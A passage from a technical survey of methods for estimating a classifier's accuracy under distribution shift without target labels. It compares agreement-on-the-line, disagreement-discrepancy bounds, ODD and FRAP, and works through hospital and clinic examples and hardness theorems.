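Baek and colleagues say that the estimate is off by at most 2 points where the linear relationships hold, but on CIFAR-10.2 it is off by nearly twice that because the agreement and accuracy lines have different slopes. Of the six shifts with good fits, CIFAR-10.2 is the only one where the slopes differ by more than chance would explain. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% and the accuracy line 83.5%, a difference of about 4 points. The fit to the agreement rates did not reveal this difference, since it was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996.

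ATC did badly on weak networks, whereas ALine-D did about equally well on weak and strong ones. ALine-D also had smaller errors than ATC on the two shifts where the linear fit was poor, although average confidence did slightly better than either method on the wildlife photographs, with an error of 4.5 points.

A user who has only one network can compare copies of it saved during training instead of training dozens more. When Baek and colleagues did this, their estimates were off by 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

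### What a straight line can hide

The method's main practical advantage is a built-in check, and confidence methods have nothing comparable. If the agreement rates do not lie on a line, as on the tumour images, the user knows not to trust the estimate.

But the check cannot detect a shift that changes only the labelling rule, such as the new threshold for hypertension. In that case the agreement line fits perfectly with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so the estimated loss of accuracy is zero. In the shifts that researchers have tried, a good fit for the agreement line goes with a good fit for the accuracy line, but nobody has derived this pattern from assumptions that a user could check.

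Source and target accuracy can also be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. To memorise mislabelled examples, a model has to give weight to irrelevant features. This may reduce accuracy only slightly on the source but greatly on a target where those features change. Anyone who then picked the model with the best source accuracy would tend to pick one of the worst for the target.

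### Proxies for the missing labels

Networks trained by the same procedure can make the same mistakes, so other researchers have trained a second model to serve as a proxy for the true labels. The classifier's error differs from its rate of disagreement with the proxy by at most the proxy's own error. For example, if the two disagree on 30% of target inputs and the proxy is wrong on 10%, the classifier's error must be between 20% and 40%. An accurate proxy therefore gives a good estimate, but the proxy's error on the target is also unknown.

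In 2020 Ching-Yao Chuang, Antonio Torralba and Stefanie Jegelka used a set of domain-invariant predictors as the proxy. These are classifiers trained on features whose distribution is as similar as possible on the source and the target. A year later Jiefeng Chen and co-workers improved the predictors by self-training, in which models learn from labels they assigned to target inputs themselves.

Both ideas can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill at the source hospital and 30% at the target. A proxy whose features have the same distribution in both places flags the same share of patients in both. If it is perfect on the source, it flags 10% of patients at the target and misses at least 20 ill patients in every 100 patients there. Self-training can correct a proxy that is mostly right, but if the proxy makes systematic mistakes, the models will learn those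 too.

### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do not try to approximate the true labels. They look for the most damaging labels that would still fit the source. Write D_S(f, g) and D_T(f, g) for the disagreement rates of classifiers f and g on the source and the target. The *disagreement discrepancy* is

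Δ(f, g) = D_T(f, g) − D_S(f, g).

If the same rule y* gives the true labels in both places, the error of f is simply its disagreement with y*, so

R_T(f) = R_S(f) + Δ(f, y*).

This is an identity. In the covariate-shift example, where the error was 4% at the hospital and 9% at the clinic, Δ(f, y*) is 5 points. Since y* is unknown on the target, Rosenfeld and Garg train another classifier, the *critic*, to agree with f on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If the critic g has at least as large a discrepancy as the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ

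R_T(f) ≤ R̂_S(f) + Δ̂(f, g) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) · log(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)],

where the hats mark values measured on samples of n_S source and n_T target inputs.

Suppose f misclassifies 8% of source examples, and the critic disagrees with f on 3% of the source and 25% of the target. The discrepancy is 22 points. With 5,000 inputs each from the source and the target and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.8 points. The error on the target is at most 34.8%, so the accuracy is at least 65.2%.

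Training needs a smooth substitute for disagreement, which can only be 0 or 1 on a given input. On source inputs the critic has an ordinary log loss, with the predictions of f as the labels. On target inputs its loss is

log(1 + exp(z_f − z̄)) / log 2,

where z_f is the critic's logit for the class that f predicts and z̄ is the average of its other logits. The loss is small when the critic strongly favours other classes.

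The bound requires Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g), an assumption that no one can test. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with f, while the true labels are not chosen for that purpose. It can fail if the search ends with a poor critic, or if the true labeling is more complicated than any critic in the permitted class. Making the class larger is not a solution, because if source and target inputs never overlap, a critic with unlimited flexibility can agree with f on every source input and disagree on every target input, which makes the bound useless. In practice, the critics are linear functions of the network's features or of its logits.

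Like most estimates, the bound also requires the labelling rule to be the same in the source and target. If the source and target inputs have identical distributions, every critic has a discrepancy of zero, and the bound equals the source error plus the sampling term, even if the labelling rule has changed.

### Discounting the overlap

Mishra and Liu noticed a problem that arises when source and target partly overlap. Training pushes the critic to agree with f on a source scan and to disagree with f on a target scan that looks the same. The critic cannot do both, and it tends to end up disagreeing more than necessary, which makes the bound too pessimistic.

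Overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) uses a source–target classifier, as importance weighting does. It multiplies the disagreement loss on each target input by the probability that the input comes from the target. A scan of a kind found only at the new hospital keeps its full weight. If a kind of scan is equally common at both hospitals, the weight is about one half, and the agreement loss outweighs the disagreement loss. ODD requires the extra assumption that f errs no more often on target inputs in the overlap than on source inputs there. In 4,000 small artificial datasets, the difference between these two error rates stayed close to zero.

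Mishra and Liu compared the bounds with earlier estimates on ten image datasets and one dataset of online comments. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each method's accuracy estimate and the true accuracy, and how often the estimate was no higher than the true accuracy. The last two columns are for networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart. COT is the optimal-transport estimate.

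| Method | Distance, ordinary networks | Not too high | Distance, adversarial training | Not too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.3 | 20% |
| COT | 7.0 | 25% | 8.1 | 18% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, features | 28.4 | 100% | 18.9 | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, logits | 15.3 | 99% | 8.8 | 75% |
| ODD, features | 25.4 | 99% | 16.6 | 93% |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 | 93% | 7.4 | 73% |

ATC and COT overestimated accuracy on most of the shifts. This is a serious fault in a clinic, where trusting a bad model does more harm than distrusting a good one. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound with logits held 99% of the time for ordinary networks, matching δ = 0.01, but it was about 15 points below the true accuracy, so a model with 85% accuracy would typically be guaranteed only about 70%. ODD narrows this gap by about three points, but its bound held only 93% of the time, so its assumptions must sometimes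 be false.

The success rate depends a good deal on the sampling term. When Mishra and Liu left it out, the logit bounds for ordinary networks held on 68% of shifts for Rosenfeld and Garg's method and 49% for ODD, and the overestimates were off by about 8 points on average. This suggests that the critics often fall short of the true value and that a margin meant for sampling error compensates. With much larger samples, the margin would shrink and the bounds might fail more often.

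Adversarial training explains the failures in the last column. When source and target features are nearly indistinguishable, a critic cannot agree with the network on source data while disagreeing with it on target data, so the bound stays near the source error even if the network does much worse on the target. With ODD, the apparent overlap also removes most of the remaining pressure on the critic to disagree. Domain-invariant proxies are trained the same way, so a user who made a network's features invariant and then checked the network with such a proxy could be misled by both.

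### A foundation model as the second opinion

The critic and the proxies all learn from the same source data as the classifier. Li and colleagues' method, fused reference alignment prediction (FRAP), uses a model trained on different data. This model is either CLIP or the similar SigLIP, both of which can classify an image by comparing it with the class names.

1. Compute the foundation model's similarity between each target image and each class name, and turn the similarities into probabilities with a temperature. Choose the temperature that brings these probabilities closest, over all the target images, to those of the classifier under test.
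2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score the image by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adding up the products.
4. On labelled source data, find the threshold that puts the right share of images below it, as ATC does, and count the target images below the threshold as errors.

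Suppose the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the foundation model gives them 70% and 30%, the averaged probabilities are about 75% and 25%, and the score is 0.65. If the foundation model instead gives them 30% and 70%, the averages are 57% and 43%, and the score falls to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.60, FRAP counts the image as correct in the first case and as an error in the second, although the classifier's confidence is 80% in both.

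FRAP with CLIP narrowly led the comparison mentioned earlier, with an average estimation error of 6.5 points, followed by a thresholded version of COT. FRAP with SigLIP averaged 7.3, ordinary COT 7.7 and ATC about 8.5. Errors varied widely between datasets. On re-collected versions of CIFAR-10, FRAP with CLIP had an error of 2.1 points and ATC about 12. On handwritten digits, FRAP with CLIP had an error of 12.4 points, while plain average confidence was off by only 2.0. The comparison does not include ALine, Rosenfeld and Garg's bound or ODD, so it does not show whether using an outside model is better than using agreement among a set of similar networks.

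It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the outside model's knowledge. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC. They present this as evidence that FRAP is robust to a bad reference, but it also means that CLIP's knowledge of images reduced the error by about 1.6 points. Treating the foundation model's answers as the true labels gave errors of 10.3 points with CLIP and 9.2 with SigLIP. The choice of temperature mattered about as much as the choice of model. SigLIP with a fixed temperature had an error of 5.7 points, lower than either version with a temperature chosen from the target data.

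Using a foundation model also doesn't guarantee independent errors, since Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies share many wrong answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP's accuracy depends on how well the foundation model performs on the target data. At a hospital with an unusual scanner, nobody has measured the foundation model's error or the classifier's.

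## Early and later methods compared on the same problem

Suppose a hospital's classifier correctly identifies 90% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. Half of the hospital's patients are ill, so the classifier's accuracy there is 85%. Three clinics want to know how accurate it would be on their own patients, for whom they have no diagnoses.

- Case A: the disease looks the same as at the hospital, but only 20% of patients are ill. The true accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 82%.
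- Case B: half of the patients are ill, but they come at an earlier stage of the disease, and the classifier detects only 60% of them. The true accuracy is 70%.
- Case C: the patients are the same as in case B, so the true accuracy is again 70%.

Clinics A and B each have two more classifiers that are exactly as good as the first, and all three are conditionally independent. Clinic C has two near-copies of the first classifier, each of which disagrees with it on a random 2% of patients.

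### Two missing equations

Every patient is either ill or healthy, and the classifier either flags or clears them, which makes four groups of unknown size. LEAP, a method from 2024, treats accuracy estimation as a system of linear equations with n² unknowns for n classes, according to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025). With two classes, the unknowns are the shares of patients in these four groups. The shares add up to 1, which gives one equation, and the share of flagged patients gives a second. The methods get the other two equations they need from different assumptions.

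Label-shift correction takes both rates from the hospital, assuming that the classifier still detects 90% of the ill and clears 80% of the healthy. Under this assumption, Clinic A, which flags 34% of its patients, has an estimated 20% who are ill and an estimated accuracy of 82%. Both estimates are correct. Clinic B flags 40%, which implies that 28.6% are ill and that accuracy is 82.9%. This accuracy estimate is nearly 13 points too high. The flagged share doesn't reveal the error, because the hospital's rates can produce any share between 20% and 90%.

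The symmetric formula of Donmez et al. uses a known class prior and assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on both classes. With the correct prior of 20%, it estimates an accuracy of 76.7% at clinic A. This is too low because most patients are healthy and the classifier is less accurate on healthy patients. At clinic B the formula divides by zero. Without the symmetry assumption, knowing only the priors would narrow accuracy to between 46% and 86% at clinic A and between 10% and 90% at clinic B.

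A confidence method can be based on the assumption that predictions are as reliable as before. At the hospital, 81.8% of flagged patients are ill and 88.9% of cleared patients are healthy. If the classifier used these two values as its confidence scores, average confidence would be 86.5% at clinic A and 86.1% at clinic B. Both averages are slightly higher than at the hospital, although accuracy is lower at both clinics.

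With three conditionally independent classifiers, further observations replace the missing equations. At clinic B each classifier flags 40% of patients, any two both flag 20%, and all three flag 11.2%. As in the example with three views, the flagging rates for the two classes are the roots of a quadratic, here

t² − 0.8t + 0.12 = 0.

The roots are 0.6 and 0.2, so the classifiers flag 60% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Since they flag 40% of patients overall, half of the patients must be ill, and the accuracy is 70%. At clinic A the three shares are 34%, 19.4% and 15.2%, so the classifiers flag 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and the accuracy is 82%. The method uses no data from the hospital. It must assume that the classifiers beat chance, because swapping the labels "ill" and "healthy" fits the same shares equally well and gives accuracies of 18% instead of 82% and 30% instead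 of 70%.

Assuming the classifiers are equally good simplifies the arithmetic, but the covariance method of Jaffe and colleagues does not require this assumption. The simpler agreement formula, which ignores the difference between the classes, gives 82.2% and 72.4%. With 1,000 patients and classifiers known to be equally good, the standard error of the quadratic's solution is about 0.9 points at clinic A and 2.8 points at clinic B, where the classifiers are weaker.

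At clinic C the same calculation is badly wrong. The first classifier agrees with each copy on 98% of patients, and the copies agree with each other on 96%. These are the rates we would see if the first classifier were always right and each copy were right 98% of the time.

| Estimate | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 82% | 70% | 70% |
| Hospital accuracy, unchanged | 85% | 85% | 85% |
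| Label-shift correction | 82% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Symmetric formula with the correct prior | 76.7% | undefined | undefined |
| Average confidence, one value per predicted label | 86.5% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Three classifiers, assumed conditionally independent | 82% | 70% | 100% |

The early and later methods both imply a class prior, so each can be used to check the other. At clinic A, label-shift correction and the three classifiers both imply that 20% of patients are ill. At clinics B and C, label-shift correction implies 28.6%, while the three classifiers imply 50% at B and 40% at C. A mismatch too large for sampling error means that at least one assumption is false. A disease registry could then help to identify which one. For example, a known prior of 50% would support the three classifiers' estimate at clinic B and contradict their estimate at clinic C.

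Real classifiers are usually neither fully independent nor copies of each other. If two of the three classifiers share errors, the three-classifier formula overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the third's. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) derives bounds on this bias. More unlabelled data does not remove the bias, and the upper bound grows as the classifiers get closer to chance. For example, suppose three classifiers have 80% accuracy and two of them agree on 70% of inputs instead of the 68% expected from independent errors. The formula then estimates 81.6% for those two and 78.5% for the third. With 60% accuracy, two extra points of agreement give estimates of 64.1% and 57.1%.

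### What confidence methods need

Real confidence scores vary from patient to patient, so they might reflect a change that two fixed values would not. Difference of confidences is correct if average confidence falls by as much as accuracy does, which means 3 points at clinic A and 15 points at clinics B and C. Average thresholded confidence is correct if the share of patients above the threshold falls from 85% to 82% at clinic A and to 70% at clinics B and C.

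At clinic A the inputs within each class are unchanged, so average confidence can fall only because the mix of classes has changed. For it to fall by exactly 3 points, it must be 10 points higher for ill patients than for healthy ones, the same as the difference between the two class accuracies. Calibration at the hospital doesn't guarantee this gap. The two fixed values above are perfectly calibrated there, yet they give an average confidence of 82.5% for ill patients and 87.5% for healthy ones. A clinic that has estimated the new prior can correct the values from 81.8% to 52.9% for flagged patients and from 88.9% to 97.0% for cleared ones, which makes average confidence 82%.

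At clinic B the correct values are 75% for flagged patients and 66.7% for cleared ones. The source data don't determine these numbers, so the scores would have to fall without any correction, mainly for the ill patients whom the classifier now clears. They may fall by roughly the right amount if early disease makes the classifier less confident, but they will not if patients with early disease closely resemble healthy ones in the data.

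Confidence optimal transport (COT) requires each class to be as common as in the source, which is true at clinic B but not at clinic A. With the two fixed confidence values, COT estimates an accuracy of 78.3% at clinic B, which is better than 86.1% but still 8 points too high. At clinic A it estimates 74.0%, which is 8 points too low. The requirement helps at clinic B because half the patients there are ill and the classifier flags fewer than half.

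### What disagreement methods need

If the clinics estimate the networks' error rate by how often two networks disagree, the estimate is correct only if they disagree on 18% of patients at clinic A and 30% at clinic B. Two equally accurate networks disagree this often when one is right on half of the patients the other misclassifies. At clinic A, this holds if it held for each class at the hospital. At clinic B, it must also hold for the new mistakes, and clinic B cannot check this with the hospital's data.

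Suppose a third of the ill patients at clinic B have a form of the disease that no network trained at the hospital can detect. Each network still detects 90% of the other ill patients, which is 60% of all ill patients. If both networks clear every patient with the undetectable form, they disagree on 13.3% of patients, less than the 15% at the hospital, so the estimated accuracy is 86.7%. The three-classifier calculation would no longer be valid either, because the classifiers would not be conditionally independent.

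These methods fail in different ways when the classifiers are near-copies of each other. At clinic C, the first classifier disagrees with each copy on 2% of patients, so taking disagreement as the error rate gives an estimated accuracy of 98%. Agreement-on-the-line compares agreement at the clinic with agreement at the hospital. The copies agree equally often in both places, so the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and the estimated accuracy at the clinic is the same as at the hospital, 85%.

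The disagreement-discrepancy bound trains its own critic instead of using the copies. The classifier is wrong on 15% of patients at the hospital, 18% at clinic A and 30% at clinics B and C. The bound is therefore valid, apart from sampling error, if the critic's disagreement with the classifier rises by at least 3 percentage points from the hospital to clinic A, and by at least 15 from the hospital to each of the other two clinics. Whether a critic can achieve this depends on the features that distinguish the clinic's patients from the hospital's.

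*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* also describes reverse classification accuracy, which trains a new classifier on the target inputs, using the old classifier's predictions as labels, and tests it on labelled source data. The idea is that bad predictions should produce a bad new classifier. But if the new classifier imitates the old one exactly, it will score 85% at the hospital regardless of the old one's accuracy at the clinic.

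### Assumptions and checks

The table sets out what each method needs besides the classifier and the unlabelled target inputs.

| Method | Needs | Assumes | Check without labels | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric formula | Class prior, not 50% | Equal accuracy on both classes | Estimate lies between 0 and 1 | Too high if the common class is easier |
| Mixture of scores | Class prior | Normal scores within each class | Fit to the histogram | Misses a subgroup that scores like the other class |
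| Three classifiers or views | Three sets of outputs | Conditional independence, better than chance | Consistency with a fourth classifier | Too high when all share errors |
| Importance weighting | Labelled source data | Covariate shift and overlap | Weights average 1, none very large | Wrong if the labelling rule changes |
| Label-shift correction | Labelled source data | Same inputs within each class | Target inputs are a mixture of the source classes | Misses a change in the confusion matrix |
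| Difference or threshold of confidence | Scores, labelled source data | The link between confidence and accuracy carries over | Several confidence measures agree | Too high after confident mistakes |
| Confidence optimal transport | Scores, source class frequencies | Same class frequencies, reliable scores | Comparison with a registry | Wrong under label shift |
| Regression on feature distance | Many labelled, shifted test sets | The real shift resembles the artificial ones | Distance lies within the range of those sets | Wrong for a new kind of shift |
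| Disagreement of two networks | A second training run | Calibrated ensemble | None | Too high when networks share errors |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Many networks, labelled source data | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Agreement rates lie on a line | Misses a change in the labelling rule |
| Disagreement discrepancy | Labelled source data, a trained critic | The critic is at least as damaging as the truth | None for the main assumption | Loose, or too optimistic if the critic is weak |

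Most of the checks can show that an assumption is false, but not that it is true. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift*, Rosenfeld and Garg similarly complain that practitioners can rarely tell how badly real data violate the assumptions of older theoretical bounds. They accept that newer estimators predict accuracy surprisingly well on the whole, but object that a user cannot verify an individual estimate.

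Steinhardt and Liang compare such assumptions to a software contract, which guarantees a certain output if the input meets certain conditions. Under the usual contract in machine learning, test error will be close to training error if the training and test data are similar. Under theirs, test error will be close to the estimate if the three views are conditionally independent. Their contract can still hold when source and target are very different, as at clinic B, but it gives no guarantee at clinic C.

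### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine the target accuracy of every classifier only if they determine p(y|x) on the target. Clinic B illustrates this. If we know only that a classifier with the hospital's rates now flags 40% of patients, its accuracy may be 82.9%, because illness has become rarer, or 70%, because illness has become harder to detect.

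The two-class case shows why. Suppose that two functions, p(x) and q(x), both fit everything one can observe, and that each gives a probability of illness for every scan. Take the classifier that predicts illness wherever p(x) is greater than q(x), and health elsewhere. Its accuracy if p is correct exceeds its accuracy if q is correct by

E_t|p(x) − q(x)|,

which is positive if p and q differ on the target, so no estimator can be right in both cases. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as identifying the best possible classifier for the target.

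The theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, so it does not rule out estimating the accuracy of a particular one. The differences between p and q may cancel for that classifier, or fall on inputs that do not affect its accuracy. The theorem also does not rule out methods that make further assumptions, such as conditional independence, which can exclude q by requiring a pattern of agreement that the data do not have.

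### Hardness results for domain adaptation

Earlier theorems concern domain adaptation, the task of learning a good classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied three assumptions: that source and target inputs have similar distributions, that some available classifier has a low error on both, and that the shift is a covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two is dropped, the other two assumptions do not guarantee successful learning. Covariate shift, though a popular assumption, is therefore not enough on its own.

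Ben David and colleagues also give pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but weighting the source to match the target greatly improves learning in one and greatly harms it in the other. This is compatible with the proof that importance weighting gives the correct target risk, because that proof requires exact weights and a source that covers the whole target. A learner has only finite samples and may have no source examples in parts of the target.

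Even good coverage may not be enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) assume covariate shift, a strong relationship between the two input distributions, and a small class of classifiers that includes one with no errors on the target. They prove that the total number of examples a learner needs still grows without limit with the number of possible inputs.

Suppose the source contains a million equally common kinds of scan. Half of these kinds always come from ill patients and half always from healthy ones, with no visible pattern. The target contains only one of the two halves, but we don't know which, so a classifier that calls everyone ill has an error rate of either 0% or 100% on the target. This is a covariate shift, and no importance weight is larger than 2. But we can tell which half the target contains only if some kind of scan appears in both the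 source and target samples. With 500 labelled source scans and 500 unlabelled target scans, the expected number of matches is 500 × 500 / 1,000,000, or 0.25.

Such results about learning also limit error estimation. If a few examples were enough to estimate the target error of every classifier in a small class, learning would be easy, because one could pick the classifier with the lowest estimate. So when learning is hard, the error of at least one classifier in the class must be hard to estimate. The error of a given hospital's model may still be easy to estimate. Real scans also have patterns that the million arbitrary kinds lack.

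The 2012 paper also proves that unlabelled data can be useful in some settings, provided that the assumptions linking it to the labels hold. In these settings, most of the required examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labelled source examples can shrink to what ordinary learning requires.

### Unlabelled samples and contaminated tests

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies a different problem, in which the evaluator has labelled examples but the model may have trained on them. Talwar explicitly leaves distribution shift aside, but asks, among other questions, whether fresh unlabelled inputs can make up for the loss of a clean test set.

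Without fresh inputs, the evaluator sees only how the model performs on the contaminated examples. Talwar compares two models that answer all of these correctly. On all other inputs, one is right and the other is wrong. The evaluator cannot tell them apart, so accurate evaluation is possible only if a small number of inputs make up most of the distribution. For example, to guarantee an average error within 5 percentage points from 1,000 examples, some set of at most 1,000 inputs must account for at least 90% of cases. Some real data is nearly this concentrated. In a large collection of Reddit posts, 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of all word occurrences, and 10,000 make up nearly 93%.

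Next, Talwar lets the evaluator run the model on as many new unlabelled inputs as it likes. Suppose each input is a string of 20 bits, all strings are equally common, and the true label is whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. The evaluator doesn't know which positions count. At least 1,024 possible rules fit ten labelled examples, and any two of them give different labels for half of all strings. A model that follows one of these rules labels all ten examples correctly. The evaluator can tell from the model's outputs on new strings which rule it follows, but not whether that rule is the true one, so the model's error rate could be 0% or 50%. Talwar proves in general that unlabelled inputs cannot bring the evaluator's error down to zero if the labelled examples don't determine the rule.

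Once there are enough labelled examples to determine the rule, a procedure called self-correction can use unlabelled inputs to detect a model that has memorised those examples but follows a wrong rule on everything else. For any of the odd-or-even rules, the correct answer for a string x follows from the answers for two other strings, a random string r and the string that marks the positions where x and r differ. The evaluator runs the model on these two strings, combines its answers, and compares the result with the known label of x. Memorising that label does not help the model, because the test uses its answers for other strings.

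Self-correction in effect finds a rule close to the model's behaviour. The evaluator tests this rule on the labelled examples, then measures how often the model's labels differ from the rule's on unlabelled inputs. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is never below the model's true error, and it exceeds that error by at most a constant multiple of the model's distance from the nearest permitted rule. The method therefore needs a known family of labelling rules with a special algebraic structure. Talwar gives results for a few such families, and nobody knows of one that contains the rule for diagnosing a disease from a scan.

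### Why published errors are not comparable

Studies that run latent-label methods and shift-based estimators on the same data seem to be rare. Steinhardt and Liang's experiment with interleaved digits is one such study, because it included a confidence-based estimate. But they built the images to have independent views, which gave their own method an advantage it would not have on natural images.

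Shanmugam and colleagues compared Dawid and Skene's model with recalibrated confidence. Both methods had some labels from the population of interest, and in the main experiments all the data came from one distribution, so the comparison shows how well the methods work with a few labels but not how well they work under distribution shift.

Papers on each kind of method mostly compare it with others of the same kind. Platanios and colleagues discuss Dawid and Skene's model and the evaluation of medical tests without a gold standard, which they regard as effectively the same problem as theirs. None of the twelve scores that Deng and colleagues compared on shifted images uses a latent-label model. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) notes that accuracy estimation without labels had received little attention. It discusses both agreement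 rates and shift-based estimators, but describes a method that uses domain-invariant proxies as the closest to its own.

Comparing published errors cannot fill the gap, because the studies measure different things. Deng and colleagues report how well a score tracks accuracy across test sets, whereas Platanios and colleagues add up absolute errors over several classifiers. Steinhardt and Liang estimate log loss, and Jaffe and colleagues mostly report the error of a combined vote. Converting one of these figures into another would require the original predictions.

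Two estimation errors may not be comparable even when both are in percentage points. Li and colleagues, who developed MOVAL for medical images, also estimated plain accuracy on their segmentation tasks. The estimates from difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence were mostly off by less than about one percentage point. These errors are far smaller than those for the Dice score, mainly because nearly all of each scan is healthy, so even a crude estimate of accuracy has a small error. Crude estimates also have small errors on the rare noun-phrase categories in NELL, for the same reason.

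The average error also depends on which shifts a study includes. Label-shift correction has no error in case A and an error of 12.9 points in case B. On a benchmark with nine shifts like A and one like B, its average error would be 1.3 points, and with the proportions reversed it would be 11.6 points. ImageNet-C, for instance, contains no shifts like case A. Tests of latent-label methods seldom report how accuracy changed from source to target, because these methods do not use a source.

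A fair comparison would need several classifiers, labelled source data, and target sets in which the class prior and the confusion matrix change both separately and together. It would also need to vary how closely the classifiers are related, from separately designed models to copies of one model trained with different random seeds. Otherwise the result would depend mainly on which of cases A, B and C the benchmark resembled.
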